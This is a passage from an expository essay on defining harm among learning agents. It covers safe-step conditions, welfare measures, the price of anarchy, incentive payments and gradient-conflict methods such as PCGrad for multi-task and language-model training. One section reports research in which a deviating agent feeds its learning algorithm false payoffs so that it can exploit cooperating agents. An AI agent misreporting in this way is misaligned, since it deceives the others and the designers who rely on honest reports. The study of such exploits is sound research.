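| Report identifying the code at fault | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and increased the number of harmless ones, so the agents were choosing safer ways to help, not just helping less.

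Choudhury and colleagues define harm almost as Balduzzi does, as a drop in reward from just before an edit to after it, but they also count harm to a team that never acts. Balduzzi's inequality can include such an outsider as a player that controls nothing. But someone has to know who the outsiders are and what they stand to lose. The researchers knew because they had built the repository, and they point out that in a real system, some of the affected parties may be unknown. Each added player also makes safety harder to achieve, as the example of the buyers shows.

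### Refusing help, and helping the wrong person

Because staying still always passes Balduzzi's test, an agent may refuse to help even when helping would not increase its own loss. The law is often just as lenient. According to *The Case Against a Duty to Rescue* (2015), Anglo-American common law imposes no general duty to help strangers, no matter how great their need or how easy the rescue. The law distinguishes active misconduct from merely failing to benefit someone.

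Many people would still blame a bystander who let a child drown in shallow water, and Feinberg's definition of harm covers wrongful omissions. Mill thought the law could force an idle man to support his children. These judgments depend on duties, which a list of losses does not contain. A designer can add a term to an agent's loss that penalises it for neglecting a duty, and gradient descent will then push the agent to help. But the designer has to decide what the duty is, because the safety test does not specify it.

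Helping is not always harmless either. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked whether an AI adviser can help well-meaning people without helping those who wish them ill. In one of their models, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss. The adviser cannot tell who is asking, so both players can read and interpret its advice. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. The researchers proved that the advice cannot then meet both of these conditions:

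- In every game, it enables the defender to calculate the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff.
- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to calculate his own best strategy.

If the defender can find her strategy from the advice, so can the attacker. He can then find his own by solving linear equations. (The proof leaves out games with certain exact ties, which are rare.)

The same conflict arises in a simpler game where the players lack information instead of computing power. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player chooses the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets ½. Without advice, both average ½. If the adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages ¾, but if it tells both players, she averages ½ again.

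If harm means a lower payoff, the private advice harms the attacker, whose average falls to ¼, and the public advice harms nobody. Yet most people would want the adviser to help the defender and would not consider the attacker's failure a harm worth preventing. The competitor example raises the same problem, but the attacker has even less right to win than the losing competitor.

Withholding part of the information sometimes avoids the conflict. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, the defender wins if she knows the situation, and in the other two the attacker wins if he knows it. Always publishing the situation leaves the defender's average at ½. Publishing it only when it favours the defender raises her average to ¾ without giving the attacker anything he can use. When the adviser can't separate the situations this way, it needs a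 way to tell the players apart. The researchers suggest vetting users or asking questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker.

### Losses and interests

Even when the right parties are in the game, their losses may not measure what matters to them. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* assumed that harming people means invading their interests, and that they have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by it. Wanting something is not enough to give them an interest in it. A football fan with no bet on a match may badly want the team to win, but a defeat brings only disappointment. People also have some interests, such as health, whether or not they want what is good for them.

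A loss function is closer to a want, because it contains whatever the agent is trying to reduce, however trivial. If an agent's loss depends very slightly on how its neighbour names files, a change to those names can fail Balduzzi's test. An update that exposes the private data of the agent's user can pass, because the user's privacy may not appear in the loss at all.

Balduzzi's choice to take the losses as given is easier to defend because philosophers have no agreed account of interests to use instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three candidates, on which a person's interests consist of pleasure, fulfilled desires, or things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

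The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that to harm people is to diminish their prospects. By this definition, one agent can harm another without increasing the other's loss, even in a safe game. In the earlier example of two learners with a shared payoff, agent 2's payoff never fell, but agent 1's learning cut the best payoff agent 2 could reach from 5.5 to 4.

### Harms that many agents cause together

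The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if those effects are imperceptible. Shrader-Frechette (1987) describes his example of a thousand soldiers who must each decide whether to pour a pint of water into a cart that serves a thousand wounded men in a desert equally. A thousand pints make a noticeable difference, though no single pint does. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* discusses a case in which many torturers each contribute imperceptibly to the suffering of a thousand victims. According to Parfit, the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

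Balduzzi's definition works well for the torturers if the victims' losses rise smoothly with the strength of the torture, because even a tiny increase in loss fails the test. The definition works less well for damage that begins at a threshold.

Suppose ten agents share a computer, and each draws 0.5 units of computing time. (This example is also not from the literature.) Each has a loss of (x − 1)², where x is its draw, so each would do best with 1 unit. An eleventh agent runs a service that crashes if the total draw exceeds 8 units, and a crash adds 100 to that agent's loss. With a step size of 0.4, each of the ten agents raises its draw to 0.9.

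Any one of these steps alone takes the total from 5 to 5.4 and harms nobody. Together they take it to 9, and the service crashes. If one agent had not taken its step, the total would still have been 8.6, so no agent could have prevented the crash by itself. Balduzzi's test passes all ten steps because the slope of the service's loss is zero at a total of 5.

This loss jumps, but Balduzzi's theorem assumes smooth losses and his test concerns very small steps. If the damage grew gradually once the total passed 8, and the agents moved in tiny steps, they would start to fail the test soon after the damage began. Agents that take large steps simultaneously would get no such warning.

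Some philosophers answer threshold cases by pointing out that people rarely know where the threshold is, so each act has some chance of crossing it. The same idea can make Balduzzi's test work here. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units, the expected loss from a crash is ten times the total draw, so its slope is 10 everywhere and all ten steps fail. But the first small draw from an idle computer fails too, so no agent could start using the computer without failing the test, even though the service can in fact tolerate 8 units.

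## Doing no harm compared with maximising welfare

Whoever runs the computer in the last example would probably let the ten agents use it if their work was worth more than the small risk of a crash. Making that judgment means adding up gains and losses across agents, which Balduzzi's definition does not involve.

### Ranking outcomes and judging changes

The simplest measure of welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. A weighted sum first multiplies each payoff by a positive number, which gives some agents priority over others. Both measures can rank any two joint actions because they assign a number to each one.

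A joint action is *Pareto efficient* if no other joint action would make at least one agent better off without making another worse off. This criterion doesn't require adding up the agents' welfare, but it leaves many outcomes unranked. If two agents divide ten units of computing time and each wants more, every division that uses all ten units is Pareto efficient, even one that gives everything to a single agent.

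A change from one outcome to another passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. When payoffs are sums of money that agents can transfer at no cost, a change passes exactly when it raises the total payoff.

To first order, a safe step leaves no agent worse off than under the present joint action, so it is a Pareto improvement in the weak sense. Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, the safety test applies to changes, but only to small changes by one agent. It cannot rank two outcomes that are far apart or show whether the present outcome is good.

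To first order, a step is safe exactly when it lowers no weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, whatever positive weights are used. This is why Balduzzi could use any positive weights in his convergence proof. If a step did reduce one agent's payoff, a sum that gave nearly all the weight to that agent would fall. Someone who maximises welfare, by contrast, has to choose one set of weights.

### Harmless learning with a poor result

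Suppose agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y, both between 0 and 1, and each agent receives the payoff

10xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

For instance, x and y could be the probabilities that the agents adopt a new file format. The new format is worth 10 to each agent if both use it, and the old one is worth 1. The game is safe because the two agents' payoffs are identical.

The slope of the payoff in x is 11y − 1. At x = y = 0.05 this is −0.45, so agent 1 lowers x, and by symmetry agent 2 lowers y. The payoff rises from 0.93 to 1 as both numbers fall to 0. No step harms either agent, but the result is not even Pareto efficient, because each agent ends with 1 and both would get 10 at x = y = 1.

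Jumping together to x = y = 1 would benefit both agents, but moving there in small steps would first make both worse off. If both agents raise their numbers together, the payoff falls to 0.91 when each number reaches 1/11, and then climbs to 10. A strict ban on harm rules out giving up 0.02 now to gain 9 later. But agents that followed the gradient of total welfare would fail in the same way, because total welfare is twice the shared payoff. Measuring total welfare shows that the outcome is bad but does not provide a learning method that avoids it.

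Conversely, a change can raise welfare and still be unsafe. Suppose only agent 1 acts, and the payoffs are 10x for agent 1 and −x for agent 2. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises agent 1's payoff by 10 and lowers agent 2's by 1, so the total rises by 9. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because agent 1 could pay agent 2 2 units and both would benefit. But even a tiny increase in x fails Balduzzi's test. If agent 1 had to pay agent 2 2 units for each unit of x, the payoffs would be 8x and x, and the game would be safe.

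### The case for each standard

A common objection to adding up payoffs is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarianism, which judges actions by total welfare, takes a way of choosing that makes sense only for one person and applies it to a whole society. Someone may reasonably accept pain today for pleasure tomorrow, but if the pleasure goes to someone else, the person in pain gets nothing in return.

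How much the separateness of persons matters for learning agents depends on whom they serve. In *Worse Together*, runs with interference had greater total value, but that did not help the users whose jobs other agents had killed. If one company owns all the agents, there are no such users, and a loss to one agent matters only through its effect on the company. Balduzzi's populations of networks could easily have a single owner, in which case the separateness of persons supports his definition less than it would in a market.

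Unlike a sum of payoffs, the definition doesn't need a common scale, which is another argument for it, whether the agents are networks or people. Training losses rarely have such a scale. If agent 2's payoff in the example above were multiplied by 20, raising x would lower the total by 10 instead of raising it by 9, but the verdict under Balduzzi's definition would stay the same. Measuring everything in money supplies a scale, but it gives more weight to agents with more to spend.

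The no-harm standard avoids such comparisons by taking the starting point as given, however unfair or wasteful it is. Suppose agent 1 holds nine of ten units of computing time, agent 2 holds one, and each agent's payoff is the square root of its share. The payoffs are 3 and 1. An even split would give each agent 2.24 and raise the total from 4 to 4.47, but any transfer from agent 1 to agent 2 harms agent 1. If the agents had started with an even split, the standard would have forbidden agent 1 from taking more.

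A do-no-harm rule also rules out any step that harms even one agent, which becomes more restrictive as groups grow. If a step is equally likely to harm or help each of ten other agents, independently, the chance that it harms none of them is 1 in 1,024.

### The price of anarchy

Research on selfish behaviour usually measures success by the agents' total cost. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection costs the two agents a total of 4 and mutual cooperation costs them 2, so the price of anarchy is 2.

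Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many known limits on this ratio follow from one short argument. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost at joint action s, and let C(s) be the total. A game is (λ, μ)-*smooth* if, for every two joint actions s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side is the sum of the costs each agent would incur if it switched to its part of s* while the others stayed at s.

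Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the cheapest joint action. At an equilibrium no agent can gain by switching alone, so C(s) is no greater than the left side. Therefore

C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s),

and if μ is less than 1, rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

The standard application is to *congestion games*, in which agents choose resources such as roads or servers, and each agent's cost rises with the number of agents using the same resource. Suppose costs are affine, meaning that each user of a resource has a cost of a times the number of users plus b, where a and b are not negative. Let z agents use the resource at s and y agents use it at s*. If one of those y agents alone switches from its choice at s to its choice at s*, the resource has at most z + 1 users. Summed over the y separate switches, the switching agents' costs on this resource are therefore at most y[a(z + 1)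 + b].

For non-negative whole numbers,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The cost of the switches is therefore at most 5/3 of what the resource costs its users at s*, which is (ay + b)y, plus 1/3 of what it costs them at s, which is (az + b)z. Adding up all the resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and

λ/(1 − μ) = (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

When selfish agents in such a game reach equilibrium, their total delay is thus at most two and a half times the minimum. When each agent is a negligible share of the traffic, λ is 1 and μ is 1/4, so the limit is 4/3 of the minimum, according to *Learning in Games* (2016).

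Three agents and six servers are enough to reach 5/2. Each server costs each user as much as the number of agents on it, and each agent has two options:

| | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| Agent 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| Agent 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents use their small sets, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If all three use their large sets, each has a cost of 5 and the total is 15. The second outcome is still a Nash equilibrium. If agent 1 alone switched to its small set, it would incur 3 for A1, which it would share with two others, and 2 for B1, so its cost would still be 5.

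### What the bound promises to learners

Roughgarden's argument also applies to learning agents that never reach an equilibrium, provided each has *no regret*. This means that the agent's average cost exceeds that of the best single choice it could have kept making by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. No agent would therefore have done much better by always playing its part of s*. Averaging the same inequalities over time then shows that the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum, plus an error that shrinks to zero, whichever no-regret learning algorithms the agents use.

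A limit also holds when agents only approximately minimise their own costs. If no agent can reduce its cost by more than a factor of 1.1 by switching, Roughgarden's formula raises the limit for affine congestion games only from 2.5 to about 2.9.

Safety gives no such guarantee. If the 10 in the file-format example is replaced with 1,000 and the agents start at x = y = 0.0005, they still end with a payoff of 1 each. The shortfall in a safe game therefore has no upper limit. However, no-regret learning can leave an agent worse off than when it started, which cannot happen under gradient flow in a safe game.

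Safety restricts the direction of agents' effects on one another, while smoothness restricts their size. Roughgarden explains that small values of λ and μ limit how much the other agents' actions can harm any one agent. Congestion games can be smooth even though every extra driver slows the others down.

A good total can hide bad results for every agent. Suppose two agents each choose between two servers, and the delay on a server equals the number of agents using it. An agent that chooses at random can guarantee itself an average delay of 1.5, whatever the other does. If both always use the same server, each has a delay of 2. The total is then 4, which is twice the minimum and within the 5/2 limit, yet both agents do worse than they could have guaranteed. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that outcomes that count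 as near-optimal by Roughgarden's standard can leave every agent in this position. No-regret learners would not keep sharing a server in this example, but someone who checked only the ratio would miss the problem.

The limit can also be too pessimistic. Piliouras and colleagues show that the equilibria that reach it in congestion games are unstable, so learning almost never ends there. In the six-server game, an agent does better with its small set if there is any chance that another agent will use its own small set. Even if each agent starts with a 90% chance of using its large set, gradient descent still leads all three to the best outcome.

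A no-harm rule would block this escape because agent 1's first step harms agent 3. The step adds load to A1 and B1, which agent 3 usually uses, and relieves only A2, so agent 3's cost rises at a rate of 0.8 per unit of probability that agent 1 shifts. When all three agents learn without the rule, each one's average cost rises very slightly from 5.06 before falling to 2.

The price of anarchy has a further weakness, similar to the problem with adding constants to matching pennies. Piliouras and colleagues prove that if b may be negative, as can happen when someone fits a cost formula to data, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if all the costs that actually arise are positive. This can happen with just two agents who have two choices each, because the ratio depends partly on constants that don't affect how the agents learn.

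Large steps can also lead to outcomes far worse than the best possible. Suppose delay on each of two identical roads grows as the pth power of its traffic. If all the drivers keep switching together from one road to the other, the total delay is always 2ᵖ times the minimum, or 16 times when p is 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard gradient learners in large populations can produce a long-run average this bad if they respond strongly to the delays they experience. The usual guarantees hold only for much smaller steps.

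### Charging for harm

A designer can also make agents pay for the harm they do, rather than forbidding it or letting others' gains outweigh it. In economics, an *externality* is an effect on others that an agent does not pay for. One remedy is a tax equal to the harm, but the tax authority then has to know how large the harm is. Another is to issue a fixed number of permits and let agents trade them, so that the market sets the price. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) surveys these remedies and adapts them to agents that learn.

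Their main tool is the *Clarke payment*. Every agent reports how much it values each option, and the system chooses the option with the highest total value. Each agent then pays the highest total value the others could have had if its wishes had not counted, minus the total value they get from the chosen option.

Suppose the earlier change, in which agent 1 gained 10 and agent 2 lost 1, consists of running a job.

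| | Run the job | Do not run it |
|---|---|---|
| Value to agent 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to agent 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 0 |

The system runs the job. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have had 0 instead of −1, so agent 1 pays 1 and keeps 9. Agent 2 pays nothing, because agent 1 gets its preferred option with or without agent 2.

An agent does not gain by lying. If agent 2 claimed that it would lose 11 from the job, the system would not run the job. Agent 2 would avoid its real loss of 1, but it would have to pay the 10 that agent 1 lost because of the claim.

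The Clarke payment gives agent 1 a reason to take the harm into account, but the money goes to whoever runs the system. Agent 2 is still worse off by 1, so the change fails the no-harm test. If the system passed the payment on to agent 2, agent 2 could claim a loss of 9 instead of 1 and collect 9.

Ng and colleagues show the same difficulty in an ordinary sale. Suppose a seller values an item at 5 and a buyer values it at 8. Under the Clarke rule the buyer pays 5, but the seller gives up the item and receives nothing. A different rule from the same family keeps both honest and leaves both better off. However, it pays the seller 8 and charges the buyer 5, so somebody else has to provide the other 3.

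For agents that learn, Ng and colleagues repeat the procedure at every time step. The reported values must include later rewards and payments. If the agents fully understand their environment, each does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do. Real learners have only estimates, and Ng and colleagues warn that honesty may be harder to ensure while agents are still learning what they value.

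Differences in foresight can also prevent the system from maximising welfare. In one of their examples, two agents want to enter a tunnel that leads to a treasure but has room for only one of them. The treasure is worth 100 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. If both report these values, agent 1 goes in and pays 90. But if only agent 1 anticipates the payment, it reports 10, the value it expects to have left after paying. The system then sends in agent 2, which values the treasure less, and charges it 10.

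Charging for harm lets it continue where the benefit is worth the charge. In an example from Ng and colleagues, two oil refineries make 20 cents of profit per litre, and one pollutes twice as much as the other for the same output. With no charge, both produce at their full capacity of 100 million litres a day. With a charge of $190 per ton of greenhouse gas, the cleaner refinery cuts its output to about 63 million litres and the other to about 51 million, and total emissions fall by about 90%. The no-harm standard would forbid any increase in emissions that hurt anyone, however valuable the fuel.

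Yet letting agents buy the right to do harm favours those with very large stakes. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not restrain an agent whose welfare outweighs that of all the others. Such an agent can outbid everyone. Under Balduzzi's definition, the strength of its preferences would make no difference.

### Payments that steer learning agents

A regulator who does not know an agent's preferences can learn them by experiment. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), a principal offers payments to a learning agent whose actions affect them both. The principal first searches for the smallest payment that will make the agent choose each action in each situation. It offers an amount for a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent accepts, and narrows the range of possible payments. It then uses these payments as the prices of the actions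 and learns which actions are worth paying for.

Helou proves that the average shortfall from the greatest possible welfare shrinks to zero if the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and exploration reaches every situation often enough. A simulation tested a simpler scheme. The agent could reach a goal quickly by polluting or take a detour that cleaned up pollution, and without a subsidy it overwhelmingly chose the fast route. A fixed subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised welfare, but the simulation does not test the theorem because the principal did not search for the right payments.

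In Helou's model, the party that suffers from pollution pays the polluter to stop, whereas under a Clarke payment the polluter pays. Both arrangements can lead to the same total welfare, though which of them avoids harm depends on the baseline. Paying the polluter leaves nobody worse off than when the polluter could pollute for free, but it harms the party that pays if that party was entitled to clean air.

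Payments can also be combined with a limit on individual losses. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider agents that follow the gradients of their own payoffs while a regulator taxes some and subsidises others. The taxes and subsidies always add up to zero. The regulator looks for the joint action with the greatest welfare among those that leave every agent, after payments, with at least its payoff at a baseline, such as the original Nash equilibrium. Yan and colleagues give conditions under which the agents' own learning leads them to this joint action.

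This comes close to combining the two standards, but it protects agents only at the end. Before then, an agent may fall below the baseline, which cannot happen to an agent that starts at its baseline in a safe game. The scheme also applies to games in which the regulator knows the welfare function and does not have to persuade agents to reveal private values. Yan and colleagues note that in some games with private information, no scheme can at once maximise welfare, balance the budget and protect every participant from loss. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) removes the regulator and studies players that learn while making such transfers among themselves.

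Yan and colleagues also found that giving one agent priority can prevent everyone from benefiting, including that agent. A small example (not theirs) shows how. The baseline gives two agents 4 each. The regulator can steer them to outcome P, which gives 6 each before payments, or to outcome Q, which gives 8 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. With equal weights, the regulator chooses P. With a weight of 0.9 on agent 1 and 0.1 on agent 2, P scores 6 and Q scores 7.2, so the regulator chooses Q. But Q provides only 8 in total, and each agent must end with at least 4. Agent 1 therefore has to give 4 to agent 2, which leaves both with their baseline payoff.

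### When one agent does not conform

These schemes assume that every agent learns in the expected way. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) asked what happens when one does not. They studied an algorithm in which each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. A contented agent nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontented one chooses at random. A higher payoff makes an agent more likely to become contented. If all the agents use the algorithm and rarely experiment, they spend almost all their time at the joint action with the greatest total payoff. This holds in every game where every group of agents that leaves someone out can affect somebody outside it.

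One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. An agent that defects alone gets 0.8, and the other gets nothing. Agent 2 uses the algorithm throughout.

| What agent 1 does | Long-run result | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the algorithm | Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Always cooperates | Agent 2 defects | 0, 0.8 |
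| Gives its own payoff double weight | Agent 1 defects, agent 2 cooperates | 0.8, 0 |

If agent 1 changes just one parameter, doubling the weight on its own payoff, defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, which beats the 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 for mutual cooperation. An agent that acts at random does a different kind of damage, because the other agents never settle on a strategy.

Shah and Marden prove that the problem is general. If an algorithm uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs, and maximises the total payoff in every game of this type when everyone adopts it, then in some game an agent can do better by switching to another algorithm. In the proof, the agent that switches keeps the original algorithm but feeds it false payoffs. It records 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9, so the apparent total is highest when it defects alone. The other agents can't detect this, because the false payoffs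 could have come from a real game.

A safe game is more robust in one respect, because its inequalities hold at every joint action. Agents that follow their gradients therefore do no harm even when another agent deviates, but the guarantee does not protect them from that agent.

In games that are not safe, a rule against unsafe steps can make exploitation worse. Suppose agent 2 obeys such a rule in the prisoner's dilemma above, and agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 could raise its payoff from 0 to 0.2 by defecting too, but this would cut agent 1's payoff from 0.8 to 0.2. The rule forbids that, so agent 2 has to keep cooperating.

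## The same condition used as a training rule

Balduzzi hoped his work would eventually help people design algorithms that "detect and avoid damaging updates". Such algorithms now exist, but most come from research on training one neural network to do several tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two tasks' gradients *conflicting* if the cosine of the angle between them is negative or, equivalently, if their inner product is negative.

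This is the safe-step condition in an open game where the agents are tasks. A gradient step on one task is unsafe for another exactly when their gradients conflict.

The two lines of research seem to have reached the condition independently. Yu and colleagues were studying why joint training stalls, not what counts as harm. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition from the same first-order approximation as Balduzzi's inequality but does not cite him.

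In 2017, the year of Balduzzi's paper, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed a similar constraint for *continual learning*, in which a network learns tasks one after another. Their method, gradient episodic memory, stores some examples from each old task. If the gradient for the new task conflicts with the gradient on any old task's examples, the method replaces the new gradient with the closest vector that conflicts with none of the old ones.

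### Removing a conflict by projection

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), changes the gradients of both tasks. Suppose task 1's gradient is (1, 0) and task 2's is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. PCGrad adjusts task 1's gradient as follows:

1. Divide the inner product by the squared length of task 2's gradient, which gives −1/2.
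2. Multiply task 2's gradient by this number, which gives (0.5, −0.5).
3. Subtract the result from task 1's gradient, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

The inner product of (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1) is zero, so the adjusted step does not change task 2's loss to first order. It still lowers task 1's loss, at half the original rate. The same procedure turns task 2's gradient into (0, 1). PCGrad then adds the two adjusted gradients to get (0.5, 1.5), and a step along this vector lowers both losses.

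In this example the plain sum of the gradients, (0, 1), would not have harmed either task. But if task 2's gradient were twice as long, the plain sum would be (−1, 2), and following it would raise task 1's loss. PCGrad would produce (0.5, 2.5), which again lowers both tasks' losses.

Yu and colleagues wanted to lower the average loss rather than protect each task. They note that conflicting gradients alone don't prevent this, because the average gradient is the right direction for lowering the average loss. They think conflict becomes a problem when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than its slope predicts and hurts the other task more. They prove that under these conditions, if the step size is large enough, a PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary step would. With very small steps, the ordinary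 step does at least as well. The case for using PCGrad to reduce total loss therefore depends on large steps, whereas Balduzzi's definition concerns very small ones.

PCGrad can also stop too early. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that it reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and projection reduces both to zero. The earlier losses (x − 2)² and (x − 1)² show the second case. If both tasks share the single number x and take small steps, PCGrad stops near x = 1 when it starts from 0, and near x = 2 when it starts from 3. Gradient descent on the sum of the losses reaches 1.5 from either start. With only one number to adjust, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed. In a large network, exact opposition is unlikely, particularly when each gradient comes from a small, noisy batch of data.

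### Three or more tasks

With more than two tasks, removing one conflict can create another. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Projecting the first against the second gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which conflicts with the third. Projecting the result against the third gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which conflicts with the second again, since their inner product is −0.25.

PCGrad handles the other tasks in random order, and the order can determine which task's loss rises. If the third gradient is three times as long, the combined step raises task 1's loss when PCGrad projects the third gradient against the first and then the second, and raises task 2's loss when the order is reversed.

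Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, solve this by projecting against all the other tasks at once. If a task's gradient conflicts with any other, their method, GradOPS, keeps only the part at right angles to every other task's gradient. In the example, the only direction at right angles to both (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) is (1, 1, 1), so the first gradient becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The other two become (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). None of the adjusted gradients conflicts with any original one, so a developer can combine them with any non-negative weights, favouring some tasks over others, without harming any task to first order.

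GradOPS is stricter than it needs to be. When task 1 conflicts with task 2 but agrees with task 3, GradOPS also removes the part of task 1's gradient that would have helped task 3. If the other tasks' gradients together span every direction, nothing is left of task 1's gradient. Zhu and colleagues say that the adjusted gradients rarely all vanish at once, and that GradOPS switches to another method when they do. They prove that with small enough steps GradOPS converges to a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small step would lower every loss.

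### Whether avoiding conflict helps

By 2023 there was good reason to doubt that these corrections were worth using. Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, counted conflicts while training image models on several tasks or types of image. Models with many conflicts early in training tended to perform badly, but among runs with few conflicts, the number was a poor predictor of performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training while the loss kept falling. On a benchmark with six styles of image, minimising the plain average of the losses gave 46.8% accuracy, while PCGrad gave 42.8%. On a benchmark of facial attributes, both methods scored about 91.2%.

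Later work on vision suggests the same. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared PCGrad with fixed weighted sums of the losses. The table shows average performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

| Dataset | Equal weights | PCGrad | Best of 20 sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes (driving) | 1.1% worse | 4.4% worse | 0.4% better |
| CityScapes (streets) | 10.6% worse | 10.1% worse | 1.4% better |
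| NYUv2 (indoor scenes) | 1.0% worse | 1.0% better | 6.7% better |

Finding the weights in the last column took 20 training runs, so the methods compared did not use equal amounts of compute. Good weights tended to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, but the angle between gradients did not distinguish good weights from bad ones. Gradient size also matters in language models. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the updates, even though the model does not learn more on those tasks.

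There may be little conflict to remove in language model pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained one model on six languages and another on six kinds of English text. The cosine between the languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1, and the gradients for the English texts mostly agreed. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing because it had almost nothing to correct. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports the same for a model trained both to interpret and to produce images, and shows that PCGrad reduces to simple averaging when gradients are nearly at right angles.

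The best evidence for conflict avoidance comes from fine-tuning. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on eight languages and tried three conflict-aware rules, including PCGrad. Another, MGDA, comes closest to Balduzzi's standard. It follows the shortest weighted average of the languages' gradients, and each step lowers every language's loss to first order. On tests in the eight languages, MGDA scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than training on equal amounts of each language.

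In the same experiment, the no-harm rule did little to protect abilities that its losses did not measure. Before fine-tuning, the largest Qwen model scored 81.8 on reading comprehension in the eight languages. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 75.3 and MGDA reduced it to 77.9, even though the fine-tuning losses fell.

Conflict avoidance has also helped in reinforcement learning. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics, chat and instruction-following together and found frequent conflicts. Applying PCGrad's projection separately to each module of the network raised the average score by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model, compared with ordinary joint training. It also beat projection over the whole network, though Hoang and colleagues found that the size of the parts made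 little difference. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning cancels the direction that different tasks' gradients share, which would leave them nearly at right angles if the tasks have little else in common. Such gradients could still conflict often, since a cosine close to zero can easily be slightly negative, but a count of conflicts would then exaggerate the damage.

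These results qualify the 2023 conclusions but don't overturn them. Conflict-aware rules can improve on ordinary or evenly balanced fine-tuning, but neither study compared them with the carefully searched weights that did best in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Avoiding conflict can also make results worse. In *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026), a system that chose which examples to learn from scored 0.076 when it ignored conflict. Penalising examples that caused conflict lowered the score to 0.059, because the penalty discarded informative examples.

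A rule that protects every objective may also override the user's priorities. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained language models on competing aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They warn that an existing conflict-averse method can shift an update too far towards the aim the user cares less about. Their version caps each aim's influence on this shift at the weight the user gave it, and they report better trade-offs than with existing methods.

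### Agents with their own parameters

In multi-task learning, one developer adjusts one set of weights. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) applies projection to agents that each control their own network. It does not cite Balduzzi either. Its method, FCGrad, gives each agent two objectives: its own expected return and the average return of all agents. Each agent calculates how each objective changes with its own parameters.

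If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, it follows only the gradient of whichever objective is currently lower, after projecting out the component that opposes the other gradient. An agent doing worse than average therefore pursues its own return without reducing the average, and an agent doing better than average pursues the average without reducing its own return.

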